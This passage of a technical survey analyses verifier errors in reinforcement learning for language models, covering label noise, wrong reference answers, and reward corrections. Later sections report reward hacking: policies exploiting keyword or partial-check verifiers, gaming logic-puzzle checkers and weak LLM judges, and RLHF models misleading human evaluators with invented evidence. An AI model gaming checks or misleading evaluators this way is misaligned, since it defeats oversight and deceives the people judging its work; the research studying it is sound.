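In both models, the two kinds of noise that break ties did more harm than the two that preserve them, but the evidence is thin. For Qwen3-8B, flipping programs separately lowered the score by 2.1 points, but the published standard deviations imply a 95% interval from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 2.

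The whole-grid flips were tested in more runs. The next table averages the last two common evaluations of each run for Qwen3-8B. The intervals include variation between runs, but not the uncertainty from testing on only 90 problems.

| Groups flipped | Runs | Score | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0.890 | | |
| 5% | 3 | 0.882 | −0.8 | −4.3 to +2.7 |
| 10% | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
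| 20% | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

Some of the policy's improvement came from a signal that was always correct. Answers without a code block received a reward of −0.25, and the noise never changed this penalty. The untrained model scored only 0.487, partly because many of its early answers ran out of space before reaching any code. Even with half of the groups flipped, the runs' best scores averaged 0.599.

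The noise was also redrawn each time the policy saw a problem. At 48 problems per step, the policy saw each problem about 33 times in 260 steps. With 20% of labels flipped, about 7 of those visits pushed it the wrong way and 26 pushed it the right way, whereas a faulty test suite would have repeated the same error all 33 times.

### Correlated errors in rule-based checkers

Real checkers' errors fall between full independence and whole-group flips. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Esther Xin examined 24,998 groups of eight answers that Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote to mathematics problems. The correlation between rule-checker errors in the same group was 0.53, with a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.56. A correlation of 0 would mean that errors were no more likely to occur together within a group than across groups, and 1 would mean that the checker was wrong about either all or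 none of the answers in each group.

Eight answers with this correlation give as much information about the error rate as 1.7 independent ones, by a standard formula from survey sampling: 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53). The correlation was close to zero for answers with units or percent signs, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. The errors may be correlated because answers to the same question tend to take the same form, so a checker that can't parse that form fails on all of them.

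Differences in error rate between questions can produce the same correlation even when the errors on each question are independent. Suppose a checker never errs on half of the questions and errs on a random half of the answers to the others. The correlation across the whole data set is then 0.33. Xin did not distinguish this effect from that of shared answer forms. Xin's figure also comes from the checkers' verdicts and the answer keys, without human labels, so it may not cleanly separate a checker's mistakes from its correct rejections.

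The figure of 1.7 is not the number of answers GRPO can learn from. If errors are independent within each question, the earlier formulas still hold with a separate J for each question. If a checker rejects every answer to a question, whether correct or wrong, all the rewards are 0 and the group has no effect. A rule-based checker's shared errors therefore tend to remove the signal from a question, whereas flipping every label in a group reverses it.

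If a checker rejects 20% of correct answers independently at random, Dr. GRPO's average update on every question shrinks to 80% of its error-free size. If the checker instead rejects every correct answer to one question in five and makes no errors on the rest, the policy trains normally on four questions and gets no update from the fifth. The average update over equally hard questions is still 80%, but the policy can improve on the fifth question only through what it learns from the others.

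Switching between rule-based checkers rarely changed the direction of the updates. Xin recomputed the advantages with four checker configurations, and between any two of them, at most 0.83% of groups had an advantage whose sign differed.

### Flipping all the rewards for a question

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards of all four sampled answers to a question together. They expected that flipping single answers would only slow training, although the results on MBPP suggest that single-answer flips do more harm. With 40% of questions flipped, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. With 50% flipped, where J is zero, training failed.

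This run hardly tests persistent errors, because questions were rarely repeated. The training set had 57,000 problems, and the published curves cover 150 steps with a batch size of 128, or at most 19,200 questions. The experiment therefore shows that the policy can tolerate errors shared by a group of answers, but not that it can tolerate the same error repeatedly.

In another run from the same paper, Lv and colleagues rewarded the model for using phrases such as "first, I need to" and never checked its answers. It still peaked at 70.2%, before its reasoning grew too long to finish, so most of the rise from 5% did not depend on correctness labels. The run with correct rewards peaked 5.6 points higher than this, and the run with 40% flips, at 72.0%, peaked 1.8 points higher. Differences this small between peak scores could be due to chance.

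Llama-3.1-8B did much worse. With 30% of questions flipped, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to zero, although J was still 0.4. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker reasoning. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) supports a broader version of this explanation. In its experiments, models tolerated noisy rewards on tasks that already suited them, and contamination alone did not explain the pattern.

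The training algorithm may have contributed. Lv and colleagues used PPO, which subtracts a reward predicted by a second network, the critic, instead of the group mean. If the policy fails a question on all four attempts, GRPO gives every answer zero advantage because the rewards are equal, whether or not they were flipped. In PPO with 30% flips, a well-trained critic predicts 0.3, so each wrong answer gets an advantage of +0.7 if the question is flipped and −0.3 otherwise. These advantages cancel on average, but a model that usually fails receives many such random updates and few useful ones.

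### Wrong reference answers

A wrong answer key does not flip all the rewards for a question. Suppose the key contains the wrong answer w. The policy gives the correct answer with probability p and w with probability q. The verifier rejects every correct answer, so ρ− = 1, and accepts only the wrong answers that match w, so ρ+ = q / (1 − p). For this question,

J = 1 − ρ+ − ρ− = −q / (1 − p)

J is therefore zero if the policy never writes w, the harmless case described earlier, and negative if it sometimes does. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.1, Dr. GRPO gives w an average advantage of 0.9 and gives every other answer, including the correct one, an average advantage of −0.1. Training makes w more common, which makes J more negative.

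*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* calls wrong labels *inactive* if the policy cannot produce them and *active* if it can. In practice, the distinction is a matter of degree. If q is 1%, w appears in 15% of groups of 16 answers and has a 38% chance of appearing at least once in three passes over the data.

Few answers match a wrong label, so most rewards can be right even when most labels are wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that used the policy's most common answer to each question as the label. At the start, only 37% of the labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. A high share of correct rewards can still be misleading. If 5% of the answers to a question are correct and 2% match its wrong label, the verifier judges 93% of answers correctly, but every answer it rewards is wrong.

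The most harmful wrong labels are a model's own mistakes, because the model can already produce them. For *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues built a dataset of such labels from wrong answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training on these labels brought the model within 5 points of the MATH-500 accuracy it reached with correct labels. Zhu and Kang (2026) took labels from this dataset for *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*.

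But 8 of the first 20 labels that Zhu and Kang examined were correct. For some problems, the key listed only one of several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had missed an equivalent form. They then used GPT-5 Pro to list all the valid answers to each problem and GPT-5 to compare the labels with them. They removed the 16.4% of the data whose labels were correct, which left 12,769 problems. In a final manual check of 100 samples, they found no errors by the GPT-5 judge. The correct labels matter because each gives its question a J of 1, while many of the wrong labels around it may have little effect.

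Zhu and Kang trained the same model with GRPO for three passes over the cleaned data, so each wrong label appeared three times, unchanged. Average accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong labels grew, by 1.5 points at 10% and 9.8 points at 100%. With only wrong labels, the model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. It also solved fewer problems than the untrained model when both had several attempts at each problem. This agrees with the contamination study described earlier, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), in which only correct rewards brought stable gains on new problems.

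Random labels did even more harm, which the distinction between active and inactive labels does not predict. When Zhu and Kang replaced the answers with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, accuracy fell 7 to 28 points below that of the untrained model, even though few answers should match a random number. Accuracy may have fallen because every match rewarded a whole number, whatever the question asked, so the errors favoured one style of answer.

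The same researchers also corrected 372 faulty reference queries in a sample of 600 database questions. Across five models, training on the original sample gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected one, so natural errors in human annotations can also harm training.

### When wrong labels are harmless and when they are destructive

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* directly compares inactive and active labels by training Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems. The inactive labels were strings that the model was unlikely to write. The active labels were wrong answers that it had just written, so a problem's label could change each time the problem came up in training. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, on which the untrained model scored 24.8%.

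| Wrong labels | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

Active labels did more harm than inactive ones at every level, and at 90% they left the model worse than before training. Inactive labels also lowered accuracy, perhaps because they left fewer questions to learn from. That can't be the whole explanation, because a run on 4,000 problems with half of the labels inactive had 2,000 correct labels and reached 40.5%, while the run with 720 correct labels and 80 inactive ones reached 44.5%. The table includes no repeated runs, so chance may explain some of these differences.

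Correct labels on other questions can outweigh active wrong ones. When half of the labels were active and wrong, the policy's most common answers at first improved about as fast on the mislabelled questions as on the others, and fell behind only later. The paper's explanation is that a step which helps the policy solve one problem also helps it solve similar ones. Let n be the share of wrong labels, γ the strength of this transfer, and G_c and G_n the average sizes of the advantages on correctly and wrongly labelled questions. The correct answer then gains ground on mislabelled questions if

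γ(1 − n)G_c > nG_n

If the advantages are equally large and γ is 0.5, this holds as long as fewer than a third of the labels are wrong. The formal result also requires that the policy initially give the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong label.

Transfer between questions may explain why even persistent, active errors sometimes do little damage. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* used each model's most frequent wrong answers as the wrong labels. Accuracy stayed close to the result with clean labels in most settings with up to 30% wrong labels, and Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science when 70% were wrong. Llama, by contrast, fitted the wrong labels almost as fast as the correct ones.

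Gupta and Joshi attribute the conflict between the reports to the type of noise. The studies that found noise harmless flipped labels at random, while the one that found it destructive used wrong labels that followed the model's own errors. The share of errors also matters. At 10%, whole-group flips on MBPP lowered scores by an average of 0.6 points, and fixed wrong answers in mathematics lowered them by 1.5 points. That gap is too small to show a conflict, given that the tasks and models differ. The results diverge at high error rates. When 40% of questions are flipped at random, J averages 0.2, so the updates still favour correct answers. When every reference answer is wrong, J is zero or negative on every question, and no correct labels remain to offset the damage.

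## False positives that the model learns to produce

A verifier that accepts any answer with a certain feature, such as a keyword, lets the model earn reward on any question by including that feature, whereas an incorrect answer key affects only its own question. As training makes the feature more common, including in wrong answers, the false-positive rate ρ+ rises.

### Why the false-positive rate climbs

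Suppose a verifier never rejects a correct answer. The policy gives a correct answer with probability p, a wrong answer that the verifier accepts with probability h, and a wrong answer that it rejects with probability n. These add up to 1, and

ρ+ = h / (h + n)

Correct answers and accepted errors both earn 1, so the reward does not distinguish them. The simplest policy has one adjustable score for each kind of answer. If training follows the gradient of the average reward, the log-odds change at these rates:

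log(h / n) changes at rate n(p + 2h)

log(h / p) changes at rate n(h − p)

The first rate is always positive, so ρ+ rises towards 1 from any starting point. The second is positive only if accepted wrong answers are more common than correct answers. With p = 20% and h = 5%, correct answers replace the accepted wrong ones, and accuracy approaches 100%. ρ+ still approaches 1, because the verifier accepts nearly all of the few wrong answers that remain. With p = 20% and h = 30%, accepted wrong answers eventually replace the correct ones, although J starts at 0.63. If the verifier made random errors with the same J, accuracy would rise to 100%.

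In a language model, all answers share the same parameters, so rewarding one kind also changes the others. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive the condition for this general case. Let u_c, u_h and u_n be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers, and let s = h / (p + h) be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. That share grows if

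(u_h − u_c) · (u_c − u_n) + s‖u_h − u_c‖² > 0

The first term is positive if an update that favours correct answers over rejected ones favours accepted errors even more. The second term grows with s, so accepted errors can become harder to remove as they become more common. For the simplest policy, the terms are −1 and 2s, so the threshold is s = ½, which is equivalent to h = p.

Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong. Supervised fine-tuning first taught the model to produce a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the verifier would accept, and 40% answers that it would reject. If the model reproduced that mixture, ρ+, the share of wrong answers that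 the verifier accepts, started at 43%. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to new questions but only 2.2% were correct, so ρ+ was above 99%. This error was unusually easy to learn because the model only had to copy the hint, which fine-tuning had already taught it to do.

### Arithmetic with injected errors

Egashira and colleagues compared many kinds of verifier error on one task, adding and subtracting three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program could compute the right answer, so the researchers could inject any error and still measure true accuracy. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with a variant of GRPO for 500 steps, with four answers to each of 64 questions per step. No question appeared twice. They chose a difficulty at which both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with a perfect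 verifier.

They distinguish four outcomes:

- Ideal: the verifier makes almost no errors throughout training.
- Delay: accuracy lags behind the ideal run but ends at a similar level.
- Plateau: accuracy rises, then stops well below the ideal level.
- Collapse: accuracy eventually falls, often to almost nothing.

The table gives accuracy on 500 new questions after training. The formatting mark is the one that opens a displayed formula.

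| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% | |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers with the formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers without the mark | 85.1% | 84.6% | Delay |
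| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts answers containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts answers containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

"Delay" is too mild a word for some of the OLMo3 results, which ended 9 to 14 points below the ideal run. The learning rate shrank over the 500 steps, so these runs may not have had enough training to catch up.

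Much of the Qwen3 model's rise from 20.6% to plateaus between 64% and 69% could come from giving its already probable answers more often, rather than from better arithmetic. The untrained model scored 53.3% when sampled at a lower temperature, which favours more probable tokens.

Accuracy plateaus because the accepted feature spreads to nearly every answer. All four answers to a question then earn a reward of 1, so every advantage is zero and learning stops. Accuracy stays at the level the policy reaches when its answers have that feature. With "Certainly", the models put the word at the start and then reasoned mostly correctly. With "python", they learned a whole style of answer that was bad for arithmetic. They wrote something that resembled a program and put an arbitrary number where its output would be.

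The collapse contradicts the rule for random errors, under which accuracy falls only if J is negative. The "python" verifier never rejects a correct answer, so J = 1 − ρ+, which cannot be negative. Every correct answer still earned the full reward, but so did every answer in the new style. The updates that spread this style also removed the policy's ability to calculate.

The pattern was the same when the main runs were repeated with three random seeds and when the model was a 32-billion-parameter OLMo3. Dr. GRPO gave similar results, except that accuracy began to fall slightly after about 200 steps when the verifier accepted approximate answers.

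### Conditional advantage

To predict which features cause a plateau and which a collapse, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a feature t:

C(t) = average of A* over the answers that contain t

A* is the advantage a perfect verifier would give. C(t) is positive if answers with the feature are correct more often than other answers to the same questions. In the earlier group of eight, the two correct answers each have an advantage of 1.73 and the six wrong answers each have −0.58. A phrase that appears in one correct and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of 0.58, and a phrase that appears only in wrong answers has one of −0.58.

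The researchers sampled 9,216 answers from the untrained model and listed three-token phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They chose 51 of these phrases, 29 with a positive conditional advantage and 22 with a negative one, and trained OLMo3 separately with each as the accepted feature. The table shows one example of each combination.

| Accepted phrase | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy | What the policy learned |
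|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | To repeat the prompt without answering |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% | To use the phrase at each addition |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | To answer correctly without the phrase |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% | To use the phrase in correct reasoning |

A common phrase with a negative conditional advantage caused collapse, while a rare one usually disappeared and did no harm. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage caused plateaus whether common or rare, because they spread along with the correct answers they appeared in.

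Gupta and Joshi summarise the drop in accuracy as following the product of a phrase's conditional advantage and its initial frequency. A single product does not fit the four examples, since "let me verify" has a negative product and did the least damage. The sign of the conditional advantage determines which outcome is a risk, and the initial frequency determines whether a harmful phrase stays in the model's outputs long enough to become dominant.

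"Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of answers and the model answered 16.2% of questions correctly, so h was below p, and the simplest policy described above would not have collapsed. Shared parameters must have favoured the phrase, perhaps because repeating a prompt is much easier to learn than decimal arithmetic.

Both quantities depend on the policy as much as on the verifier. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, never wrote "python" during training, so the verifier that had ruined the other two models did not harm it. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, the instruction-tuned model collapsed at nearly every tolerance, whereas the base models had only plateaued. Egashira and colleagues suggest that it could already produce near misses, so rewarding them did not push it to improve.

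### A stricter verifier that did more harm

Suppose the right answer is 100. One verifier accepts anything from 90 to 110, and a second accepts only 100 to 110. The second accepts only some of the wrong answers that the first accepts, so its initial ρ+ is lower and its J is higher.

Egashira and colleagues also tested one-sided ranges of this kind, some above the right answer and some below it. Training with these verifiers also drove ρ+ close to 1, but final accuracy was lower than with the two-sided range, especially for OLMo3. This is probably because a two-sided range rewards overestimates and underestimates alike, while a one-sided range always pushes the policy in the same direction. An audit based on initial error rates would rank the one-sided verifiers higher, even though they led to lower final accuracy.

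The effect also depends on how consistently the verifier makes the error. When it accepted wrong answers containing "python" only 80% of the time, learning was slow but neither model fully collapsed, and Qwen3 began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models did not learn to use the word and otherwise learned almost normally. When the error is inconsistent, correct answers still earn a higher average reward than wrong ones (by 0.2 in the 80% case), however common the word becomes.

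Some features are also hard for a policy to control. When the verifier accepted wrong answers whose length fell within a certain range, ρ+ mostly stayed below 0.3 and learning was delayed. The policy could hit wider ranges more easily, so ρ+ was around 0.5 and learning came closer to a plateau.

### False negatives that the model learns to avoid

Systematic false negatives did much less damage. When the verifier rejected correct answers that contained the formatting mark, the models stopped using the mark and then learned normally. A model whose answers are rejected this way can gain reward only by giving correct answers in another form, so training still rewards correctness.

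This held even when almost every correct answer failed. Egashira and colleagues built a verifier that rejected any answer in English, so ρ− began close to 1. Qwen3 switched to Chinese, and OLMo3 confused the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. ρ− then fell quickly and accuracy rose, though later than when the verifier rejected a mark that was easy to drop. But the policy needs some form of answer that the verifier accepts. If the verifier rejects every answer in a subject, the policy can't learn from that subject.

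Combining this verifier with a false positive for "Certainly" caused OLMo3 to collapse completely. It only delayed Qwen3, because Qwen3's switch to Chinese kept the English word out of its answers.

### Occasional use of a correct verifier

If using a perfect verifier at every step is impractical, a developer might use it at only some steps. In runs that would otherwise plateau, Egashira and colleagues found that using a perfect verifier at one step in ten was mostly enough to turn the plateau into a delay. In the "python" runs, this only slowed the collapse, and preventing it took a perfect verifier at every second step. A perfect verifier stops helping once the policy almost never answers correctly, because all four answers then score 0 and every advantage is again zero.

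In most of these runs, the faulty verifier's ρ+ still rose to 1. The models learned to combine the accepted feature with correct reasoning, so the faulty verifier accepted everything and contributed no signal. The models learned arithmetic only from the perfect steps.

Detecting false positives requires some judgement from outside the training record. Moya and colleagues prove that no training record, however complete, can show whether a verifier accepts wrong answers if the record's only information about correctness is the verifier's rewards. Their proof compares two cases with the same verifier, one in which every accepted answer is correct and one in which some are wrong. The rewards are identical in both cases, so the updates and logs are too. A person who reads the answers adds information about correctness that the proof assumes is absent.

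Their remedy is to audit some of the accepted answers. Each update also pushes the model away from the accepted errors that the audit found, leaving out any part of that push that would change how fast total acceptance grows. If accepted errors then become less common while acceptance keeps growing, correct answers must become more common. On the digit task, this raised accuracy from 2.2% to 97.2% when every accepted answer was audited and to 95.2% when a quarter of them were. The method's guarantee assumes that the audits cover all accepted errors and that the verifier has no false negatives.

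### Leaky tests that did little damage

The errors in these experiments were artificial, but Zhang tested natural ones, using the lenient MBPP test suites described earlier. Zhang registered the main analyses before collecting the data. One set of runs rewarded Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct for passing the original tests, and the other rewarded it for passing the extra tests. Both used GRPO on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps, with five random seeds and no KL penalty. Zhang then used the extra tests to score the models from both sets on 292 other programming tasks.

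Training on the original tests gave a reward 8.37 points higher, but accuracy on the other tasks was only 0.20 points lower. The one-sided 95% upper bound on this loss was 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang set in advance. However, accuracy improved little in either set of runs, rising by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the unseen MBPP tasks and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on the other benchmark, so a loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of the average gain.

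The policy did not produce more false positives as training went on. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests averaged 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Runs of 800 steps with two other models also showed no increase, although for one of them the test could easily have missed a rise of about four percentage points.

The untrained model's answers already showed which tasks would tend to produce false positives. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task before training and recorded what share of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives among rewarded programs during training. On tasks where at least one sampled program had passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Untrained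 models also produced most of the same characteristic wrong outputs, so the tests seem to have rewarded mistakes the models already made rather than led them to learn new ones.

### What separates the cases

On MBPP, the policy produced false positives from the first step. In 12% of groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so all of the positive advantage went to programs that failed the extra tests. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends on whether the policy can find and reproduce an error, yet they class these false positives among the errors it cannot exploit.

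A better explanation may be that the MBPP leaks had nothing in common. "Python" earned a reward on every arithmetic question, so each update strengthened the same habit. A missing test case lets a particular bug earn a reward on one task, and learning that bug does not help with the next task. On the leakiest channel, the 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were all different.

A natural verifier with a general loophole supports this explanation. Gupta and Joshi describe logic puzzles in which the policy must infer a rule from labelled examples, but the checker tests only whether the answer labels those examples correctly. A policy can therefore pass every puzzle by listing each example's label, without inferring the rule. One model trained with verifiable rewards did this on up to 74% of hard tasks. In a training run that used this checker, reward and true performance began to diverge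 after about 250 steps. Policies also learn to exploit language models that act as judges. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that, with a weak judge of medical answers, the share of newly credited criteria that stronger judges unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65%. This share showed no upward trend under a strong judge.

The models also differed in how much they learned. With perfect verifiers, the arithmetic models gained 65 and 77 points, while Zhang's gained 2 or 3. A model that has barely changed during training has had little chance to learn any new behavior, so the MBPP result does not show that the same tests would be harmless in longer training or with a larger model.

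### Human evaluators after RLHF

People can also accept more wrong answers as a policy learns what persuades them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured evaluators' errors before and after the models were trained. One 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about long stories and wrote arguments for its answers, and another wrote programs. The question-answering runs used either a reward model built for that task or one trained on general chatbot preferences. The programming reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests, which imitated the simple checks people had written in a pilot study.

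Paid evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions per task, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program. The table shows their false-positive rate on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise cannot be due to the model failing different questions after training.

| Task and reward | ρ+ before RLHF | ρ+ after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
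| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of answers that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, while correctness barely improved. The trained model invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and contradicted itself less. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test an evaluator wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. Models trained on true correctness misled people far less often.

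Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later disputed how far this finding applies to ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, they report that the training code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story. The policy could rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise it, so the policy could earn a higher reward almost only by arguing more persuasively. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

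Chandna and colleagues repeated the story experiment for the general reward model, using full stories, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they went back to the shortened stories and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation, so the evaluators' false-positive rates in the corrected setting are unknown. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that the original experiment shows whether, or how much, ordinary RLHF leads models to act on that incentive.

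*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating, but empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other kinds of misleading language became more common in a simulated marketplace. The study did not measure how often evaluators accepted a wrong answer.

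## Correcting rewards with estimated error rates

A developer who knows how often a verifier errs can adjust its rewards so that they are right on average. This idea underlies the Natarajan loss for flipped labels. El Mansouri and colleagues apply the idea to policy-gradient training, as do Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. These corrections use only overall error rates, so they can't identify which labels are wrong.

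### The backward correction

Random errors turn the true reward r* into an observed reward r̃ that averages ρ+ + J r*. Solving for r* gives the corrected reward:

r̂ = (r̃ − ρ+) / J

An accepted answer earns (1 − ρ+) / J and a rejected one earns −ρ+ / J. When both error rates are 10%, these rewards are 1.125 and −0.125. A correct answer is accepted nine times in ten, so its average reward is 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1. A wrong answer is accepted one time in ten, so its average reward is 0.1 × 1.125 − 0.9 × 0.125 = 0. Both averages equal the true reward, so the average Dr. GRPO gradient is the same as it would be with correct labels.

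The correction also increases the variance of the rewards. For a given answer, the variance is ρ−(1 − ρ−) / J² if the answer is correct and ρ+(1 − ρ+) / J² if it is wrong.

| Both error rates | J | Reward if accepted | Reward if rejected | Variance for a given answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.13 | −0.13 | 0.14 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.44 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 1.31 |
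| 40% | 0.2 | 3.00 | −2.00 | 6.00 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 5.50 | −4.50 | 24.75 |

Correcting the rewards, like raising the learning rate, increases the useful part of the update and its random variation together, so the policy still needs just as many answers to learn the same thing.

### Estimating the clean standard deviation for GRPO

As noted earlier, GRPO's normalization cancels the backward correction, which only shifts and scales the rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also change the number that GRPO divides by. With correct labels, that number would be σ = √(p(1 − p)). They estimate its square from the noisy group:

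Z = variance of r̂ in the group − [r̄ ρ−(1 − ρ−) + (1 − r̄) ρ+(1 − ρ+)] / J²

Here r̄ is the group's mean corrected reward, which estimates p. The subtracted term is the variance that labelling errors add. Z equals σ² on average, and the algorithm divides by √Z.

In large groups, the correction multiplies the ordinary GRPO gradient by σ̃ / (Jσ). When both error rates are 10%, the multiplier is 1.25 for a question the policy solves half the time and 2.0 for one it solves 5% or 95% of the time. The correction therefore restores the extra weight that GRPO would give very hard and very easy questions if the labels were correct.

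In small groups, Z is a rough estimate. The next table applies the formula to the groups of five that El Mansouri and colleagues used, with ρ+ = 0.2 and ρ− = 0.1.

| Accepted answers out of five | Z | Advantage if accepted, GRPO | Advantage if accepted, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.22 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

The correction most affects groups with a single accepted answer. If the policy always fails a question, 41% of the groups for that question will contain exactly one accepted answer. That answer must be a false positive, and the correction doubles the push towards it.

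Z can also be negative, in which case the algorithm replaces it with a small positive number. At the error rates that El Mansouri and colleagues measured for their two mathematics reward models, this happens whenever the reward model accepts four answers out of five. Dividing by the square root of that small number can then make the group's advantages very large.

### The forward correction

The backward correction needs both error rates. Cai and colleagues also derive a forward correction, which needs only the false-negative rate. It reweights the terms u(y) in the policy gradient so that the average update points in the same direction as the clean one, although it may be shorter. These weights have that property:

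accepted answer: ρ−

rejected answer: ρ− − 1

For a correct answer, the average weight is (1 − ρ−)ρ− + ρ−(ρ− − 1) = 0. For a wrong answer, it is ρ+ρ− + (1 − ρ+)(ρ− − 1) = −J. The average weight is therefore J(r* − 1). Subtracting a constant from the weight doesn't change the expected gradient, so the expected gradient is J times the clean gradient, and the false-positive rate affects only the length of the update.

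However, these weights are the observed reward minus the constant 1 − ρ−. Uncorrected Dr. GRPO also subtracts a baseline and produces J times the clean gradient, up to the small group-size factor. Used this way, the forward correction does not change the average update, and even a wrong value of ρ− would not change that update's direction. Any benefit must come from the random variation in the updates or from how the correction combines with GRPO's normalization. Gupta and Joshi note that both methods apply their corrections after normalization, which would cancel them if they were applied earlier.

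A fixed baseline can increase the random variation. If the policy solves a question 5% of the time and both error rates are 10%, the average squared weight is 0.70, compared with 0.12 when the baseline is the mean reward. At a 95% success rate, both averages are about 0.12. But the weights stay between −1 and 1 as J approaches zero, while the backward correction's rewards grow without limit. Cai and colleagues found that the forward version converged faster and stayed stable under heavier noise.

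### Estimating the error rates

El Mansouri and colleagues estimated both rates by running the reward models on the sample of correct and altered solutions described earlier, which they drew from 20% of the training questions. They counted a positive score as acceptance.

They also derive how many examples this takes. Let m be the number of correct or wrong examples, whichever is smaller. The estimate of J is within a relative error δ of the true value, with probability at least 1 − η, if

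m ≥ 2 log(4 / η) / (δ²J²)

With 747 examples of each type, this bound guarantees at 95% confidence that the estimate of J is within 0.108 of the true value. That margin is 23.5% of the estimate for Llama3.1-8B-ORM and 18.4% for AceMath-7B-RM. Guaranteeing a margin of 10% of J would take about 4,100 examples of each type for Llama3.1-8B-ORM, and about 22,000 for a verifier with J = 0.2. The bound is conservative. The usual binomial formula gives narrower 95% intervals, about ±0.045 and ±0.036 for the two models respectively.

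In Dr. GRPO, a wrong estimate changes only the length of the average update. If the estimate of J is 10% too high, the reward term is 9% too small. An error in ρ+ that leaves J unchanged has no effect, because subtracting the group mean removes it. In GRPO, the separate rates matter because both appear in Z.

Error rates measured on altered solutions may not hold for the policy's own mistakes, and this could matter more than the sample size. If AceMath-7B-RM accepts 20% of the policy's wrong answers instead of the 2% measured on altered solutions, J is 0.41 rather than 0.59, and the corrected update is 69% of the length it would have with clean labels.

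The training results give another reason to doubt these estimates. AceMath-7B-RM had a higher estimated J than Llama3.1-8B-ORM (0.59 against 0.46), but without correction it produced a less accurate policy in all three comparisons, by 11.5 points in one of them. Either the error rates differed on the policy's answers or the errors were not random.

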